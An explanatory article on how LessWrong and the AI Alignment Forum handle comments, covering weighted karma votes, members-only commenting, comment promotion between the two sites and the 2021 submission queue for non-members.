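# Agreement votes, inline reactions and members-only commenting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

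## Comments, karma and weighted votes on LessWrong before the changes

LessWrong is a discussion website about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Together with a smaller sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, it hosts much of the public discussion of AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Authors publish essays and research results there, and readers dispute them in the comments. Between 2018 and 2023, the people who run the two sites changed how commenting works. When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, only approved members could comment on it directly. In 2022, LessWrong's comments gained a vote for agreement, separate from the existing vote for quality. Labelled icons that a reader can attach to a single claim inside a comment followed in 2023. Each change affected who could criticise research or how many people would notice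 the criticism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 on a modified copy of the code behind Reddit, the link-sharing site. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the plan for a 2017 relaunch by Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves, reported that almost every developer who tried to contribute to the old code gave up. The three rebuilt the site from scratch. *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding appeal on Manifund, explained that their team first worked under the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, and later moved to its own charity, also called Lightcone Infrastructure. The charity still runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and relies largely on donations. In December 2025, it reported that almost twice as many people had visited LessWrong that year as in previous years.

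### Why alignment researchers post there

The reason researchers give most readily for posting on LessWrong rather than in academic venues is speed. David Krueger's essay *Publish or perish* urges alignment researchers to submit their work to academic venues. In the comments, a researcher who had just left neuroscience for LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" and pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can read the argument under a blog post. Another researcher said that writing for machine learning conferences could halve the useful work some people and projects get done, or worse. He added that when he contacts neuroscientists about their papers, they sometimes tell him he may be the first person outside their collaborators and referees to have read the paper closely.

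Krueger thought his colleagues were missing out on a lot of value. People who write only for those they already talk to never reach outsiders with relevant expertise, and they also avoid competing with them. One commenter who writes for both kinds of venue warned that referees would quickly dismiss some forum research for repeating work its author had never heard of. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* complained that most readers find new work by following particular researchers and the Alignment Forum, which does little to encourage openness to new ideas. In *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026) proposed a journal with paid reviewers. They granted that forums are quick, but objected that forums don't certify quality and that attention there drifts towards whatever is fashionable.

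The comment section is the only review that much alignment research will get. Nobody on LessWrong has a journal editor's job of picking referees and making sure the author reads their reports. Other readers' votes largely determine which objections people see.

### How a thread displays its comments

A reader can reply to the post or to any comment under it, and each reply sits indented below the comment it answers. Readers can sort comments by newest or oldest, but the usual order puts the highest score first, and replies move up or down with the comment they answer. *LW Update 2018-11-22* (2018), a notice from the site's developers, said that an insightful answer to a mediocre comment ends up buried with it, and that some users attach unrelated remarks to the top comment to give them a chance of being seen.

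Low scores also hide comments. In the site's early days, a comment at −4 was hidden by default, and for a time users had to give up 5 points of their own karma to reply to a comment at −3 or below. The rebuilt site collapses low-scored comments until a reader clicks on them.

The November 2018 update went further by shortening comments by default in any thread with 25 or more. It cut most comments to 300 characters but showed up to 1,000 characters of those with more than 20 points. The developers wanted newcomers to get a quick overview of a long discussion instead of reading the first two conversations and leaving. Many users hated it. One called the feature an encouragement to skim, and another complained that nobody can really read half a comment. The team soon roughly doubled the visible text, lowered the threshold for the longer limit to 10 points, applied that limit to all comments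 from the past two days, and added a switch to turn the shortening off.

One participant in that discussion noticed that the first 25 comments compete on even terms, but later ones arrive in a thread where the already popular comments take up more of the screen and so keep collecting votes. This is a particular problem for criticism, since a careful rebuttal of a technical post may take days to write, and most of the voting may be over by then.

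### Karma and the weight of a vote

The score of a post or comment, called karma, is the sum of its upvotes and downvotes. A user's karma is the total score of their posts and comments. LessWrong's moderators ask people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of.

Votes do not all count the same. Vote weight, the number of points one vote adds or removes, rises with the voter's own karma. Since 2018 each user has also had a choice between a normal vote, which takes one click, and a strong vote, which takes a longer press of the button (on a phone, a second tap). jimrandomh and other contributors to the site's guide to voting list these weights:

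| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Since February 2020, a normal vote has been worth at most 2 points. Before that, a user with 25,000 karma had a normal vote worth 3. The developers said they chose the steps for strong votes because the numbers felt right, and that the steps roughly follow a logarithmic curve. Over much of the table, each additional point of weight requires about twice as much karma.

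Suppose five people vote on a comment that criticises a popular post. Four like the comment, and the fifth, who has the most karma, does not.

| Voter's karma | Direction | All vote normally | Only the first votes strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | down | −2 | −9 |
| 3,000 | up | +2 | +2 |
| 600 | up | +1 | +1 |
| 150 | up | +1 | +1 |
| 40 | up | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **+3** | **−4** |

Nobody has changed their mind between the two columns. One person has held the button down for longer, and a comment that four readers out of five wanted more of now has a negative score. Had all five voted strongly, the total would have been +8. Had only the voter with 40 karma done so, it would have been +4. (The example leaves out the vote that an author automatically casts for their own comment. At first that was a strong vote, so a fresh comment's score depended mostly on who had written it.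 *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) made it a normal one.)

How often this happens depends on how users choose to vote. In the discussion under *Vote Strength*, the page that hosts the weights, one user reviewed six weeks of their own voting history and found strong votes on fewer than 1 or 2 percent of comments. The user also reported often casting strong votes during community controversies, but there were none in those six weeks. This is only one person's record, but if the habit is common, strong votes are rare on ordinary days and more common during disputes, when critics have the most to lose from them.

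### The case for heavier votes, and against

*Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* originally justified weighted votes as protection against trolls. It proposed a scheme called "Eigenkarma", in which a person's vote counts for more when trusted users have upvoted that person. A commenter on *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview* wanted the trust to start from a few accounts named by the operators, and told them not to worry about whether this looked fair. The commenter was concerned about Sybil attacks, in which one person opens many accounts and votes with all of them, which is trivially easy if every account has an equal vote. The developers built a simpler system that weights votes only by a user's karma total, but it also makes Sybil attacks less effective. A participant in the *Vote Strength* discussion recalled that weighting was also meant to keep a surge of new users from swamping the site's culture.

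These arguments justify the low vote weights at the bottom of the table better than the high ones at the top. A site can keep out fake accounts by ignoring votes from anyone below a modest threshold, as Stack Exchange does. Giving a veteran 16 points and an established user 6 requires the stronger premise that people with a lot of karma are better judges of what others should read. LessWrong's developers believed something like this. They thought those who had contributed most to the site's ideas should have more influence over its discussions, and they worried that counting all votes equally would reward clickbait and tribal writing, as it does elsewhere on the internet.

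*Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed"), a post that was online by March 2021, attacked that premise. It argued that status already distorts people's picture of what is true, and that weighted votes make this worse by pushing well-known users to the top of the front page and the comments. Users could choose not to see weighted scores, but the author thought this option was nearly useless and guessed that about 5 percent of users chose it. The post's proposals included dropping the weighting, or sorting comments at random or by how much discussion they had started, though the author did not really expect any of this to happen.

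Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted LessWrong's voting system, raised further objections. *Revisiting the Karma System* observed that comments get far fewer votes than posts, so one or two strong votes stand out. It also argued that the most active users, who have the most karma, tend to be the most committed to the community and the most likely to share its beliefs, so giving their votes extra weight amplifies existing groupthink. A commenter on *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* was astonished that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Defenders reply that experienced users mostly recognise good writing, and that well-reasoned dissent still gets upvotes.

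Karma also compounds. Upvotes raise a user's karma, which gives that user's votes more weight, and heavier votes do more for the writers whom the user favours. Each further point of weight takes much more karma, as the table shows, which slows the compounding considerably but does not stop it.

### One score for quality and agreement

Giving everyone equal votes would not have stopped voters from using the same two buttons to answer different questions. A reader may find a comment careful and relevant but wrong. Upvoting it shows other readers that the comment has support, while downvoting it moves it down the page, where fewer people will consider its argument.

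Users noticed this almost as soon as the site existed. One early user, who argued that votes should reflect quality, admitted to being tempted to downvote a comment at the thought "Well that's obviously wrong". If people vote that way, the user wrote, only comments that fit the group's opinion will rise. The user proposed separate buttons for agreement and disagreement. On a site full of atheists, a well-argued defence of theism could then earn an upvote and a "disagree", while an off-topic announcement that physicalism is true could earn a downvote and an "agree". Another early user doubted that a rule against voting on agreement could work, because people are too strongly inclined to use a simple voting system that way and nobody can enforce the rule. That is a good reason to give voters a separate button for disagreement rather than ask them not to express it.

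*Improving on the Karma System*, written while comments still had a single score, proposed keeping karma as a social reward and adding a five-star scale for the quality of the writing and thought. A reader could then use karma to thank someone for a friendly contribution without endorsing its reasoning. But the two ratings leave no obvious place for disagreement, and a reader who thinks a comment's conclusion is false may well give it fewer stars.

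Some votes are meant to move a comment towards a target score, not to express approval or agreement. A commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* gave the example of two comments that each seem to deserve 10 points, one of which stands at 18. The commenter might leave the other alone and strongly downvote the one at 18, so its author would see a strong downvote from someone who thought the comment was good.

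Not everyone wanted to remove disagreement from the score. Some users argued that downvoting wrong comments makes good ones easier to find and may teach people to write better. Others thought the early site had too little downvoting of any kind, and warned that online communities die when nobody defends their standards. Both arguments are persuasive where voters can recognize mistakes. But in alignment research, experts often disagree, so a downvote for being wrong may only show that the commenter holds a minority view. Whether or not the comment is wrong, downvotes lower its ranking, so fewer people read it. The commenter also loses karma, which can eventually reduce the weight of their own votes.

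## The Alignment Forum opens in 2018 with members-only commenting

Some alignment researchers wanted a forum that was quieter than LessWrong and where most of the people replying would know the field. Such a forum had existed since 2015, but it served only one branch of alignment research, and by 2018 many of these researchers had stopped posting there.

### The Agent Foundations Forum

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public in March 2015. Researchers had used it privately for several months, according to MIRI's launch notice, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Early posts dealt with questions such as how an AI system could improve itself without losing its original goals.

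Everyone could read the forum, but only invited members could post and comment freely. Outsiders could sign up with a Facebook account and contribute links and comments. These contributions, including any criticism of a post, stayed hidden from the public until two members had clicked "Like". A member could reply after the first Like, but the reply also stayed hidden until the second.

MIRI had a practical reason for keeping the forum separate from LessWrong. In *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), one of the organisers recalled that academics sent to LessWrong had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

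Commenters on that post objected to the forum's narrow scope. Its draft rules discouraged posts about advances in AI and machine learning, and one commenter called the result an "anti-rationalist ivory tower". The commenter argued that theory and practice normally advance together, and that MIRI could start with existing problems, such as recommendation systems that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. A researcher working for MIRI replied that it is easier to solve the safety problem first for an imaginary computer with unlimited processing power, and scale the solution down later. The organisers softened the wording of the rules but kept the focus on theory. That made the forum awkward for anyone who thought MIRI's whole approach was wrong, because the evidence for that view would come largely from machine learning research, which the rules discouraged people from posting about.

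By 2018, many alignment researchers were posting on LessWrong instead of the old forum. This troubled one contributor to the old forum, who had hoped it would eventually attract the whole field and could not follow alignment research on LessWrong without combing through many unrelated posts. Another researcher said they had avoided the old forum because they thought it was for "pages of equations". A third preferred to have everyone on LessWrong, where people from different backgrounds would come across each other's work. These researchers wanted a way to see only the alignment posts, but some also wanted to keep the larger audience, and a separate website could not easily provide both.

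### The beta and the launch

On 10 July 2018, the LessWrong team announced a beta version of the Alignment Forum, which would replace an older forum that was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. The team had been discussing the replacement for months with the people behind the old forum. It also wanted to bring in researchers who took other approaches to alignment.

During the beta, one user asked whether authors on the new forum would receive replies from LessWrong or mostly ignore them. The developers were still deciding how to handle this, but said that researchers posting on the new forum wanted LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

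The AI Alignment Forum formally opened on 29 October 2018, and the team planned to close the old forum and import its posts. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka wrote that most scientific fields have to balance specialists' need to talk to people who share their background with newcomers' need for a public discussion in which they can learn and prove themselves. He advised people who wanted to do alignment research to start by commenting on the forum's posts on LessWrong.

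The founders estimated that 50 to 100 people were working in the field and planned for about that many members. They were arranging for moderators from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to invite members, since these moderators would know the researchers around them better than website developers could.

Some years later, a member of the site's team explained the closed membership more fully in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a post by a researcher who had applied three times without a reply. When the team was planning the forum, almost every researcher it consulted said they would not take part in an open one, because discussion on nearly all open forums is so poor. For them, closed membership was "almost the full value-add". This is the team's summary of private conversations, but it fits the history of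 the old forum, whose organisers had also wanted to keep academics away from LessWrong's other topics.

The same team member explained why the new forum was nevertheless tied to LessWrong. People rarely check several websites, and earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular participants. Many of the researchers the team most wanted already read LessWrong often. The team member expected that a completely separate forum would have failed like the earlier ones.

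### What 34 early users wanted

Before the launch, the team surveyed everyone it had invited to the beta, and 34 people replied. One question asked whether the connection with LessWrong would lead them to contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant it didn't matter. The mean answer was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3.

If all 34 answered this question, at least 17 chose exactly 3, and at most 16 expected to contribute more because of the connection. So the prospect of LessWrong readers discussing their work discouraged almost none of these researchers, but at least half did not see it as an attraction either. The survey could easily have missed people who disliked LessWrong, since they had less reason to join the beta or answer the survey.

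The respondents also rated how often they wanted to see eight kinds of post, supposing that they saw one post a day. A rating of 1 meant once a year, and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. The team published the averages again in 2021, in *Welcome & FAQ!*:

| Kind of post | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research on alignment | 4.4 |
| New alignment research based on machine learning | 4.2 |
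| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Explanations and summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with a doubtful or indirect link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Ordinary forecasting of general AI | 2.2 |

Much of the field's criticism belongs in the third row, which includes arguments about why people pursue one research programme and not another. Respondents wanted almost as much of this as of new results, so having their assumptions questioned was not what they disliked about open forums.

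The 34 respondents predicted that together they would write 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about three comments per post. By the time of the 2021 FAQ, the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers, or about two posts and nine comments a day over nearly three years. Many of these researchers had not answered the survey, so the totals can't be used to test the prediction, but the number of comments per post remained small, at four or five.

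### How comments move between the two sites

The two sites share code and a database, and an account on one works on the other. Whenever a member posts or comments on the Alignment Forum, the text also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply.

A post or comment that a non-member writes on LessWrong also appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it. Every comment on the Alignment Forum is also on LessWrong, but many LessWrong comments on the same posts never appear on the Alignment Forum.

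Any member can promote another person's comment to the Alignment Forum. When a member answers a LessWrong comment with a reply marked for the Alignment Forum, the software promotes the original comment too, since the reply would make little sense without it. The launch rules also allowed every member to promote posts, but at one stage only eight people could do so, and other members used a button to suggest posts to those eight.

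A non-member whose comment a member has promoted keeps control of it and can answer replies to it on the Alignment Forum. The permission covers only discussion of that person's own content. To join a different thread, he or she has to go back to LessWrong and wait for another promotion. (From August 2021, non-members could also submit comments on the Alignment Forum itself for review.)

In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the site's team member compared Forum members to curators rather than authors, because members decide what others see. Most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members. This is consistent with the 2021 figures, when several hundred people had contributed and membership was still estimated at 50 to 100.

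Promotion was common but not dependable. The team member estimated that relevant, high-quality comments usually reached the Alignment Forum within a day, but acknowledged that a few members did almost all the promoting. One person who had used the forum for some time did not know that members regularly promoted comments from LessWrong. Another member described their own promotion of posts as haphazard. An administrator answering the question *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* mentioned a transition period in which nobody had been actively paying attention to promotion. During such a period, a good criticism could stay off the forum because no one was looking for it.

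Members' own comments could also be missing from the Alignment Forum. Around the time of the launch, one user of GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for LessWrong, complained about having to move comments there by hand and sometimes having to remember to do it.

### Alignment Forum karma

Posts and comments on the Alignment Forum have a second score, Alignment Forum karma, which LessWrong marks with the Greek letter Ω. Readers see both scores on LessWrong but only the Ω score on the Alignment Forum.

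Members can change the Ω score by voting. Non-members can too once a member has promoted something they wrote, because they can then earn Alignment Forum karma. Votes from either group on an Alignment Forum comment change both the Ω score and the LessWrong score, while anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score.

The strength of a vote on the Ω score depends on the voter's Alignment Forum karma, however much karma the voter has on LessWrong. Suppose that the table of vote weights given earlier applies to both kinds of karma, and that three people strongly upvote a member's comment:

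| Voter | LessWrong karma | Alignment Forum karma | Added to LessWrong score | Added to Ω score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong veteran, never promoted | 12,000 | none | +9 | 0 |
| LessWrong veteran with a few promoted comments | 12,000 | 150 | +9 | +3 |
| Alignment Forum member | 3,000 | 1,200 | +7 | +6 |
| **Total** | | | **+25** | **+9** |

The member has the least influence of the three on LessWrong and the most on the Alignment Forum. If the first veteran had strongly downvoted the comment instead, its LessWrong score would have been 7 rather than 25, but its Ω score would still have been 9.

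The team wanted the Ω score to better reflect what technical researchers thought. It protects a comment from mass downvoting by people outside the field, so a technical objection that bores or annoys most LessWrong readers can still score highly on the Alignment Forum if researchers find it useful. But with so few voters, one or two can determine the score, and they may well work in the research programme that the comment criticises.

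Alignment Forum karma also helped determine who was considered for membership. Under the launch rules, the software would recommend a person to the moderators once members had often promoted that person's work and given it a lot of karma. A newcomer could therefore become a candidate by writing good criticism on LessWrong, if members noticed it.

### The same criticism from a member and a non-member

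Suppose a member publishes a post on the Alignment Forum on Monday morning. It reports that a new training method stops a language model from lying. An hour later, a critic points out that some of the test questions were also in the training data, so the model may only have memorised the right answers. Here is where readers would find that comment, depending on who wrote it:

| Moment | Member's comment on LessWrong | Member's comment on the Alignment Forum | Non-member's comment on LessWrong | Non-member's comment on the Alignment Forum |
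|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, an hour after the post | Visible | Visible | Visible | Absent |
| Monday evening, after LessWrong users have replied and voted | Visible, with replies and both scores | Visible, with the Ω score but without non-members' replies | Visible, with replies and a LessWrong score | Absent |
| Tuesday, if a member promotes it | No change | No change | Visible, now with an Ω score too | Visible for the first time |
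| Tuesday, if nobody promotes it | No change | No change | Visible | Absent |

(The member wrote the comment on the Alignment Forum, and the non-member wrote it on LessWrong.)

On LessWrong, readers can see both critics' comments from the first hour. On the Alignment Forum, they can see only the member's objection on Monday, so those who read the post that day without visiting LessWrong may accept the result without knowing that anyone has questioned the test. If a member promotes the non-member's comment on Tuesday, some of those readers will already have moved on.

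If a post's author answers a non-member's criticism with a reply marked for the Alignment Forum, the criticism also appears there. If the author doesn't reply, the criticism stays on LessWrong unless someone else promotes it. An author who would rather not draw attention to an objection therefore has a reason to ignore it, but can't stop other members from promoting it to the Alignment Forum.

### What a non-member loses

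The 2018 rule limited where non-members' criticism appeared, but they could still publish it on LessWrong at once and get replies the same day, even if no member ever promoted the comment to the Alignment Forum. In this respect the new system was much more open than the old forum, where outsiders' comments stayed hidden until two members liked them.

How much a non-member loses depends on who reads only the Alignment Forum. Researchers who already use LessWrong can find the full discussion there, but someone who follows a link from a colleague or a paper may not know that a second comment section exists. The team saw it as an advantage that people could share Alignment Forum links without worrying about the quality of the comments, but this also means that outsiders are likely to see the version of a thread that most often lacks criticism by non-members. An average post has only four or five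 comments, so one missing objection can change a reader's impression of how well the work has stood up.

The forum's defenders accept some losses of this kind. One commenter on the 2021 FAQ wrote that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the forum is worth their time, "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good material that never gets promoted. A new research result may only be delayed, since its author can post it again or build on it later. But a criticism is most useful while people are still deciding whether to believe the post it answers.

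In September 2026, direct commenting without review was still limited to members, according to the forum's FAQ page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* The page still described members as curators and put their number at 50 to 100. The founders gave the same figure in 2018, so it is probably not a recent count.

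## Objections to closed membership and the submission queue of 2021

In 2019, a LessWrong user who was not a full member asked why the Alignment Forum showed only one of their posts. That post compared decision theories, which are accounts of how a rational agent should choose. The user thought three of their other posts, including one on deliberation, were more relevant to alignment. They asked the team to explain how it chose posts, give them more control over the choice, or remove all of their writing from the Forum. They made the last request because they worried that visitors to their Forum profile would judge their alignment work by an unrepresentative sample.

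The user couldn't tell whether a missing post meant that every moderator had read it and decided against it, or that the moderators were busy and nobody had looked at it. The site replied that the second explanation was more likely, but the user could find that out only by asking in public.

### Three applications and no answer

Two years later, Peter Hase also got no response when he tried to become a member. Hase was a doctoral student studying interpretability, or what goes on inside machine learning models. He described the experience in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

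Hase applied twice in 2020, adding details of his research the second time, and heard nothing. He was then writing a long review of interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member. In December, Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it to the Forum. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the Forum himself. Hase applied a third time, and again nobody replied. A week before publication, in April 2021, Shen asked again, and Hase finally learned that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them.

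When the review appeared on the Forum, Hase could not reply there to comments on his own work. A moderator had offered to promote his LessWrong comments to the Forum, but Shen ended up handling the comments and corrections alone. A week or two later, the moderator turned Hase down for membership. It then emerged that nobody on the team was responsible for admitting people, and that the moderator did not want to decide alone and would be too busy to look into it for several weeks.

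Hase accepted that the Forum needed a standard for membership. He objected that he could reach the team only through a friend, and that it had taken him about six months to find out how admission worked. He also thought closed membership kept out people who would have improved the discussion.

Hase expected people in universities and industry to take the field less seriously if they learned that they could not join its main forum. He said that candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because it would lose them an offer. Sending newcomers through LessWrong might make things worse, he thought, because they would see it as a site about rationality. The site also prominently featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*. Hase feared that AI safety could become politicised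 as climate change has, though he allowed that he might be worrying too much.

### What went wrong, and what was policy

Habryka apologised and responded on behalf of the site. Part of the problem was miscommunication. Shen had written to the moderator on Facebook Messenger, and the moderator had treated the messages as a casual chat between friends. The team usually answered questions sent through the site's chat button within a day, but Hase had never realised what the button was for, and Shen had switched it off years earlier and forgotten about it.

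Leaving applications unanswered, however, was policy. Habryka explained that the team did not reply to them individually but consulted them when it next decided to invite people. The form warned that the Forum accepted very few new members and recommended LessWrong instead. Hase replied that when he pressed "submit" on an application, he expected a response. He was right to expect one. Applicants could not tell from the warning about low acceptance that nobody would write back, and the team could have explained this in an automatic message with almost no effort.

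Hase could not answer comments because of a bug. The software let a post's main author reply on the Forum without being a member, but the developers had not extended this to co-authors. Habryka said he would write the fix that night and expected it to be live by the end of the week. The bug was unrelated to the membership standard, but it meant that only one of the review's two authors could reply directly to criticism on the Forum.

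### Members as curators

Habryka defended the high standard mainly by arguing that members act as curators, while most authors publish on the Forum without being members. Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to state it clearly on the website.

This is a good reason to be careful about who can promote other people's work, but not a reason to require the same level of trust for commenting. The Forum granted the two permissions together, but the team could have let more researchers comment freely without letting them promote anything, as it already did when non-members answered comments on their own posts. The team would still have needed some standard for commenting to keep the researchers who had wanted a closed forum, but that standard could have been lower.

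Hase also asked whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said the team had considered this and decided that it was not, at least without more highly relevant papers or excellent references. He admitted that he might be overlooking much of the work in interpretability, because researchers there could publish in ordinary computer science venues more easily than people doing the theoretical work he knew best. He had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and said he might later feel silly about having decided against Hase.

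So the decision depended partly on which research the administrators happened to follow. This is a serious weakness in a forum where people criticise research. Someone from an unfamiliar part of the field may notice mistakes that the regulars miss, but the people who decide on membership are less likely to know them.

An administrator who handled approvals said they would look through a person's comments on Forum posts and ask whether they would reliably promote comments like these. People could also get in because the administrator recognised their name and thought well of their alignment work, or because they attended an event whose participants the team wanted as members. Before one such event, the administrator reviewed a batch of old applications and approved three or four people. Applying therefore sometimes worked, but two of the three usual routes favoured people with a reputation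 or an invitation. Hase warned the team against looking like an "old boys' club".

One of the Forum's designers said the membership standard was so vague because it is hard to know in advance who will be a good member. The designers therefore set a high and unpredictable bar, and tried to make up for it by making membership matter as little as possible. The designer thought this was plainly not working, but still feared that open access would bring in many poor comments. It is much easier, they pointed out, to open a forum than to close it again once standards have slipped. They later said Hase had largely persuaded them that the Forum should be more open, but they did not know how to do it without adding too much work.

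The moderators could have kept a high bar and been more open about it. Hase had suggested publishing acceptance rates or examples of successful candidates' work. Either would have given applicants some idea of their chances and left the moderators free to use their judgement.

### Whether a journal is more open

The two men also disagreed about what makes a forum closed. Habryka argued that most academic discussion happens in private, and that alignment researchers hold far more of theirs in public than researchers in almost any other field. Anyone could comment through LessWrong and expect a reply, whereas most journals have no comments. He compared membership to being a journal editor or sitting on a conference committee, which is at least as hard to achieve.

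Hase considered a venue open if a stranger had a way to take part. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference and, if the reviewers accept it, go there and discuss it. He said it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get his post onto the Forum. In a later reply, collected in *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, he explained that by access he meant being able to post and comment directly where the discussion was happening, rather than only reading it or needing someone else's approval to join.

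Another researcher in the thread said the Forum had clearly made alignment research easier for the public to read. After hearing how promotion worked, they also thought the Forum was easier to write for than an academic venue, but said they had not thought so before and did not expect academics to think so either. To them, posting on LessWrong did not look like submitting to the Forum, because nobody seemed to be making a considered decision about the post.

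This resolves much of the disagreement. Habryka was right that commenting on LessWrong takes far less effort than writing a paper, and that a non-academic would find it much easier than getting to know people at conferences. But outsiders can see how to submit work to a conference, and they eventually get a decision. An outsider who followed a link to the Forum had no obvious reason to look for the comment section on LessWrong.

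The website made this confusion worse. Visitors who were not logged in saw a comment box with a "Submit" button. When they pressed it, the site prompted them to log in, and if they were not members, the box and their text then disappeared. Habryka agreed that this was a terrible experience and promised to fix it. A notice told logged-in non-members that an administrator had to approve them, but not that they could comment on LessWrong. One Forum author planned to end some posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong version so that non-members could respond.

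### The argument over queues

Hase most disliked having to wait passively. A non-member could post on LessWrong and hope that someone would promote the post, but had no official way to request this or to learn why it had not happened. Habryka suggested messaging the team if a day had passed without a promotion. He received only one or two such requests a month and could handle ten times as many. The number of requests is a poor measure of demand, since even long-standing users of the Forum did not know how promotion worked.

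Hase wanted to be able to submit work directly and be told why if the Forum rejected it. Habryka was reluctant because almost all the researchers and online commenters he had consulted had had bad experiences with submission queues. Comments awaiting approval can go days without replies or votes, and someone may spend dozens of hours on a long post before learning that nobody will see it. He estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three people working full time. He expected writers to become angry and demand explanations if moderators rejected submissions without giving reasons.

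He had similar doubts about giving people temporary membership. Almost everyone he consulted expected those who failed the trial to be disappointed or angry, however clearly the team told them not to count on a place. Habryka recalled feeling this way after internships that he had known were unlikely to lead to a job. Hase understood the concern, but said he suspected that a community unwilling to try out new people didn't want to grow.

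Hase proposed a compromise in which the team would promise one sentence of feedback and no more. Hase argued that people who knew what to expect should not feel cheated by a short answer, and that anyone who did resent it would surely also resent getting no feedback.

That is convincing for people who would have asked anyway. But a queue may attract submissions from people who would otherwise have been content with LessWrong, and Habryka expected to reject most submissions. A more open process could therefore reject and disappoint more writers, even if it treated each of them better. His objection about hidden comments was easier to meet, because the team could publish a submission on LessWrong while deciding.

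### How the queue works

Habryka had drafted a system along these lines before the discussion ended. He thought the team could probably manage the reviews and said he would reverse the change if it could not. Another participant suggested letting members work through the queue together, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow. Habryka wanted the administrators to do it themselves for a few months first, to understand what problems came up.

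The queue opened in August 2021. The Alignment Forum's original FAQ had simply sent non-members to LessWrong. The updated one, *Welcome & FAQ!*, gave them a second route:

| | Before August 2021 | Since August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a non-member can write | LessWrong | LessWrong or the Alignment Forum |
| How a decision comes about | A member or administrator notices the text, or the writer contacts the team | The writer submits it on the Forum |
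| Time limit for the decision | None | Three days |
| Explanation for a rejection | None promised | At least one sentence |
| Visible on LessWrong in the meantime | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a non-member finds a flaw in an experiment on Monday and submits a comment on the Alignment Forum. The comment appears on LessWrong at once, where the author and everyone else can reply and the critic can still edit it. According to *AF Non Member Submission Success*, a message shown after submission, the critic can track it on their profile page. An administrator should have accepted or rejected it by Thursday. Acceptance covers the critic's later replies in the same discussion, so a long exchange needs only one decision.

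A three-day wait can still make an objection too late for a post's first readers, but the critic no longer needs a member to notice the comment or the criticised author to answer it.

According to the FAQ, administrators do consider a submission's reception on LessWrong when deciding whether to accept it, and a submission is probably a good fit if several Forum members are discussing it. This helps a critic only if the objection has already started an argument among specialists, although an administrator can also accept a comment that specialists have overlooked.

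LessWrong's moderators also screen posts by newcomers. When one newcomer tried to publish a proposed measure of AI alignment, a moderator told them not to expect approval for any version of the text as a first post. The newcomer then raised the matter in an open discussion thread, and LessWrong banned the account. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the newcomer described this as gatekeeping that would produce an echo chamber, and said they had wanted criticism and to know if they were wrong. A reader there found the rejected post very hard to follow, so the moderator's decision may well have been reasonable. Still, the promise of immediate publication on LessWrong is most useful to people who are already allowed to post there.

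The queue would have let Hase get work onto the Forum without a friend's account, but it would not have solved the problem of becoming a member. The 2021 FAQ described the usual route to membership, which was to contribute consistently on LessWrong and have the work promoted. It warned that professional alignment work, even very good work, was not enough, and that an offer would probably come only after several members were excited by what they had seen. It did not give the acceptance rates or examples Hase had asked for.

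### Admission in 2026

Some people still thought the Forum was closed to them after the queue opened. In 2023, a LessWrong user complained that decent posts about AI were getting lost among the rest and wanted a less formal place for long drafts on the Alignment Forum. "I'm not even allowed to post on alignmentforum!" the user added, although non-members had been able to submit posts for well over a year. The user may not have known about the queue, or may not have counted asking for permission as posting. One reader of the 2021 FAQ had foreseen that people might not know about the queue and recommended mentioning submissions in the FAQ's title.

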